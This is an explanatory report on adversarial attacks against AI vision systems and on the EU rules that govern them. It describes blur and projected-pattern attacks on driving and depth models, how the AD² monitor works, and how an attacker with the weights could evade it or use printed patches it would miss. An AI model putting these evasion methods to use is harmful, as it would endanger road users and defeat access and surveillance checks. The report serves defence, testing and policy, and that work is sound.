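A working lidar doesn't help much if the driving software relies mainly on the camera. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a simulator and disturbed only their cameras. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser. The table gives each network's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each mistake (0.7 for running a red light, for example, or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle):

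| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Both networks combine the sensor data internally, which isn't the same as checking one sensor's answer against another's. The score can also hide a loss of safety. With every eleventh frame blurred, Interfuser finished the route but incurred a penalty of 0.7, which corresponds to running one red light. Without an attack, it incurred no such penalty but ran out of time. The researchers used a single route of 1.1 kilometres, and some of their other attacks did less harm when they were stronger, so only the large drops in score are informative.

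### Two cameras with the same weakness

A pair of cameras might seem to provide a cross-check, but stereo depth estimation has a weakness of its own. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. With focal length f in pixels, distance B between the cameras and shift s in pixels, the depth is

Z = f · B / s.

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a distance B of 0.3 metres between the cameras, a car 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels between the two pictures. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one picture to its neighbour in the other. It would then place the car at 12 metres if it measured a shift of 25 pixels, or at 20 metres if it measured 15.

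The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September press release, describes an attack of this kind. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system viewing it from behind wrongly placed part of the vehicle close enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small pattern in the right place was enough to exploit it.

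This attack doesn't seem to depend on published weights, since any regular pattern can confuse the matching. Even without an attacker, a striped fence can have the same effect. Lidar would help because it measures distance directly. The team also developed software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong depth, and tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle. The release doesn't give success rates for the attack or the defence.

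### Monitors that look for an attack

A monitor checks the input for signs of an attack and leaves the driving or recognition to the main model. Sahu and colleagues' monitor, AD², compares overlapping pictures from three cameras with one another, and compares each set of pictures with the previous one. It then labels the current set as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur, electrical interference with the camera, or faint changes that create ghost objects.

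They tested it on 1,780 normal sets and 2,670 attacked ones. These are the results beside two older methods:

| Monitor | Attacked sets labelled normal | Normal sets labelled as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AD² | 0% | 0% |
| CyberDet, a larger network | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| LAP4, a measure of sharpness | 59% | 10.2% |

AD² adds very little delay, taking only 0.16 milliseconds per set on a graphics card. False alarms could be a bigger problem. At 20 sets a second, CyberDet's 2.5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. AD² raised none in the test, but with only 1,780 sets, its true rate could still be up to about 0.17%, or roughly 120 an hour. An integrator can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once every ten hours on average, they would still need about 30 hours of normal driving without one.

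The test used only attack types that AD² had seen in training, and none of the attackers tried to evade it. Sahu and colleagues argue that evasion would be hard because it would require very precise sound waves or electrical signals. That may be true of the blur and the interference, but the ghost objects are ordinary pixel changes, and an attacker with the monitor's weights could optimise them against both models.

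Printed patches are a more basic problem for AD², which looks for inconsistency between cameras or frames. A patch on a lorry is a real object, so it appears in all the cameras that face it and moves smoothly from frame to frame. The monitor would therefore be unlikely to flag it. AD² is better suited to attacks on the camera or its signal. An integrator worried about patches would need a monitor trained to find them, and the same questions about false alarms and evasion would apply to that monitor.

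### Safe fallback and human review

An alarm is useful only if the product can respond safely. A door lock can ask for a card, a website can hold back an upload, and a car can slow down or hand control to its driver. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car, but they haven't built one.

Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit the controller for Interfuser's smaller losses under attack. But the same caution made it drive slowly and stop needlessly, so it ran out of time when it wasn't under attack.

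A fallback also gives attackers another target. Someone who wants to immobilise a robotaxi could trigger its monitor instead of putting a cone on the bonnet, and an intruder who can't fool a face lock might guess the four-digit fallback code. The fallback therefore has to be as hard to abuse as the system it replaces.

Human review works best when there is time for it and the attack is visible. Suppose a station's cameras see 50,000 people a day and flag 1% of them for review. At 30 seconds each, the 500 reviews take about four hours. But someone wearing a pattern that hides them from the face detector never appears among the 500. To catch these attacks, the operator would also have to review a sample of the unflagged video.

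### Replacing a model in products already sold

When somebody publishes an attack on a popular model, the integrator must find which of its products contain the affected version. A bill of materials makes this easier. The integrator must then choose or train a replacement, test it and send out a signed update. A detector is fairly simple to replace because the new one's output has the same form, although the integrator has to set the score threshold again. A more robust model may be too large for a small camera's chip.

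Replacing a face encoder is harder because embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable, so a lock with a new encoder can't match anybody to its stored embeddings. The integrator has to compute new embeddings from the original photographs, which some products delete to protect privacy, or ask everyone to enrol again. Re-enrolling 2,000 employees at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. Until that is finished, the lock has to run both encoders, which lets an attacker target the weaker one.

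An update can protect against patterns made for the old weights, but not necessarily against new patterns. An old pattern may still work if both models come from the same public model, so the integrator should test it against the replacement. The product should also block reinstallation of older versions, since otherwise anyone with access to it could restore the weak model.

For cars, UN Regulation 156 on software updates also requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, they need the authority's agreement before installing it.

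### Which European laws apply

Two EU laws matter most here. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their use. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices in general. They treat the products in this field quite differently:

| Product sold in the EU | AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist | From 2 December 2027 | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
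| Lock that checks one person's claimed identity | Not through the Act's biometrics list | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Commercial software that blurs faces | Not through the Act's biometrics list | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Passenger car | Only through future type-approval rules | Excluded |

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of these, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page also gives software that finds selected public figures in media archives as an example of a high-risk use. A broadcaster's archive tool could therefore face stricter rules than an office door lock, even if both use the same public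 encoder.

Listed systems that don't pose a significant risk can be exempt, but draft Commission guidelines from 2026 interpret the exemptions narrowly, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements for AI in products covered by certain safety laws, such as the one on toys, now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission must still specify which duties it will limit for some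 of these products.

Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. This could discourage an integrator from replacing a weak model if the replacement counts as a significant change.

### What the AI Act says about attacks

The central requirement, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 calls for measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. It therefore covers both attacks on a model's input and backdoors that an attacker could plant in a public model.

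Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" differently from machine-learning researchers. In the Act, robustness concerns accidental errors, to which systems must be "as resilient as possible". Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, where the standard seems slightly lower. The striped patterns can fall under either category, since a car that misjudges its distance to a striped fence has a robustness problem, but the same error is a cybersecurity problem if somebody projects the stripes to cause it.

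The Act leaves the choice of test and pass mark to technical standards. The Commission had asked for these by April 2025, but they arrived too late for the original timetable. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including the model, followed by an assessment of the whole system. That rule would be useful for integrators because a public encoder would get its own test even if the finished product seemed to work well.

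They also warn that the choice of metric affects how robust a model looks. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on ordinary inputs and on altered ones. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 70% under attack and another from 60% to 55%. The second has the smaller difference, but the first is more accurate in both conditions. A standard should therefore require reporting both accuracies and the attack used.

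For now, firms have only general checklists. One item in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* is whether a firm has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A firm might satisfy this item by testing in fog or poor light, without trying any optimised attack.

In most cases, Article 14 of the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system before anybody acts on it. This review helps if an attacker has made the system mistake one person for another, but not if the attacker has hidden a face.

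### The missing contract

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, normally the firm that sells the finished system under its own name. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act regulates AI systems, with separate rules only for general-purpose models. The publisher of a face detector or a sign classifier therefore has no duties for the model itself. CLIP and DINO probably fall outside the general-purpose rules too, because the criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines mainly describe very large models that can generate text, speech, images or video.

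The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or other component. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. But paragraph 4 exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. *Recital 89* only encourages these suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards.

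The exemption depends on the licence, and integrators may misjudge whether it applies. Ultralytics offers its software under either an open-source licence or a paid one, and a firm that buys the paid licence could presumably ask for a written agreement. InsightFace publishes its code under an open licence but allows its pretrained models to be used only for non-commercial research, so a firm that sells a product with those models needs separate permission and shouldn't assume that the exemption applies.

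The exemption also doesn't cover everyone who gives software away. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that open-source AI systems generally fall outside the Act unless somebody puts them on the market or into service for high-risk, prohibited or certain other regulated uses. Someone who releases a complete watchlist system for free could therefore have the full duties of a provider.

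The July amendments require the original provider of an AI system to help a firm that turns it into a high-risk system. The provider must tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the provider has clearly said that the system is not for high-risk use. Many publishers of public models will not have this duty, because they supply a component rather than a system or because their terms rule out high-risk use.

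### Security law and its gaps

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses free components more directly. It requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence with every third-party component, including open-source software that nobody sells. The Act's introduction suggests checking that a component receives regular updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, and running further security tests. The first two checks could have helped with the compromised Ultralytics releases once advisories appeared. They are unlikely to reveal that an adversarial patch can fool a detector, because vulnerability databases mostly list software faults.

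A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainer and fix it in its own product. The Act calls organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use, but don't sell it themselves, open-source software stewards. They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines. Individuals who publish software without a commercial purpose mostly have no duties.

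Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. They include regular security tests and, for most products, at least five years of security updates, which should make it easier to replace weak models.

It isn't clear how well the Act fits model weights, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. A product that contains weights is certainly covered. The Act also forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a detector's weakness to adversarial patches counted as one, almost no camera with an ordinary detector would be legal to sell, so authorities will have to decide which weaknesses a manufacturer may leave in place.

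The revised Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it has happened, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product but exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer who builds that exempt software into a product can still be liable if the software makes the product defective and somebody is hurt. An injured pedestrian could sue the carmaker, but probably not the volunteer who published the detector.

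### Vehicles

In *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, Squire Patton Boggs expects much automotive AI to count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a vehicle that needs type approval (official permission to sell a vehicle model). But the label has few direct consequences. In the Act's original wording, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, only a few articles apply to these products, and Article 15 is not one of them.

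The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under certain other laws. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists this among the current duties. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* shows that the other laws include Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles covered by that regulation, so carmakers' security duties also come from type-approval rules.

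Those duties come mainly from UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certified process for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. For each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, choose protections and test whether they work. The authority checks some of these protections on a sample vehicle. The regulation's list of example threats mostly covers networks, updates and data, and doesn't mention adversarial patches. A manufacturer would have to test its protections against patches if it included them in the risk assessment, but otherwise it may never do so.

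ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers setting safety requirements, choosing data, testing, and monitoring after sale. It mainly addresses AI that performs badly when nobody is attacking it, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity. An adversarial patch that exploits a detector's ordinary weakness is both a safety and a cybersecurity problem, so a carmaker with separate teams for each has to decide who tests for it.

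NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (latest edition March 2025), describes evasion and poisoning attacks in detail and warns that many defences have failed against stronger attacks. It is the most useful of these documents for designing a test, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. None of the laws and standards described here requires every product with a vision model to be tested against an attacker who has the model's weights and a stated amount of time.

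### The argument over who should test

Maintainers have good reasons to resist more duties. They give their work away under licences that disclaim any warranty, earn nothing from most of the products that use it, and usually don't know what those products are. A detector good enough to count birds may be unsuitable for a car. If publishing a model made its author liable for every later use, many volunteers would stop, and integrators would have fewer models that outsiders can inspect.

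Integrators reply that they can't test what they don't understand. A building firm that fine-tunes a detector to spot workers without helmets may have one programmer and no security researcher. It also makes little sense for thousands of firms to repeat the same work. If 5,000 integrators each spent $10,000 on testing one popular model, they would spend $50 million, while one thorough test by the publisher might cost $200,000. Every integrator could use the publisher's results to decide where to start, though each finished product would still need its own test.

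Buyers have the least information. A shop that buys a watchlist camera usually can't tell which public model is inside, whether anyone has attacked it, or how the camera behaves when its detector fails. The AI Act will improve this for high-risk systems by requiring their instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. But buyers won't learn much from a figure if the instructions don't name the attack, and people who buy a door lock may not get a figure at all.

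The maintainers' case is strongest when they are volunteers and weakest when they are companies that use free models to sell licences or services. The integrators' case is reasonable for a small firm with a low-risk product, but much less convincing for a carmaker, which can hire experts and is the only party that can test its whole vehicle.

### A workable division of duties

Publishers could reasonably document each model's origin, training data and known failures, and provide a contact for people who find new ones. They could also issue machine-readable warnings about weak models, as package maintainers already do for malicious releases. Commercial publishers could add results from a standard white-box attack and the code to repeat it. A shared fund or a public testing body would have to pay for this testing for volunteers, perhaps from fees on commercial integrators.

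Integrators would be responsible for the finished product, whatever licence its components came with. They would test it against an attacker who has its exact weights and knows its defences. If the product has a camera, the test would use printed patterns and, for comparison, matching plain objects. Integrators would also have to show that the fallback works and that they can replace the model in products already sold. A small firm could buy the test from an independent laboratory, and a product that can't hurt anyone or grant anyone access would need only a simple version.

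Standards bodies would have to specify what the attacker knows, how long the attacker has, and which failures of the whole product count. Testing only a fixed set of attacks would encourage developers to train against the test, so the laboratory should spend part of its time designing new attacks for the product. The buyer would then get a short statement listing the attacks tried, how often each made the product fail, how often the product raised a false alarm, and the date when the manufacturer will stop repairing it.
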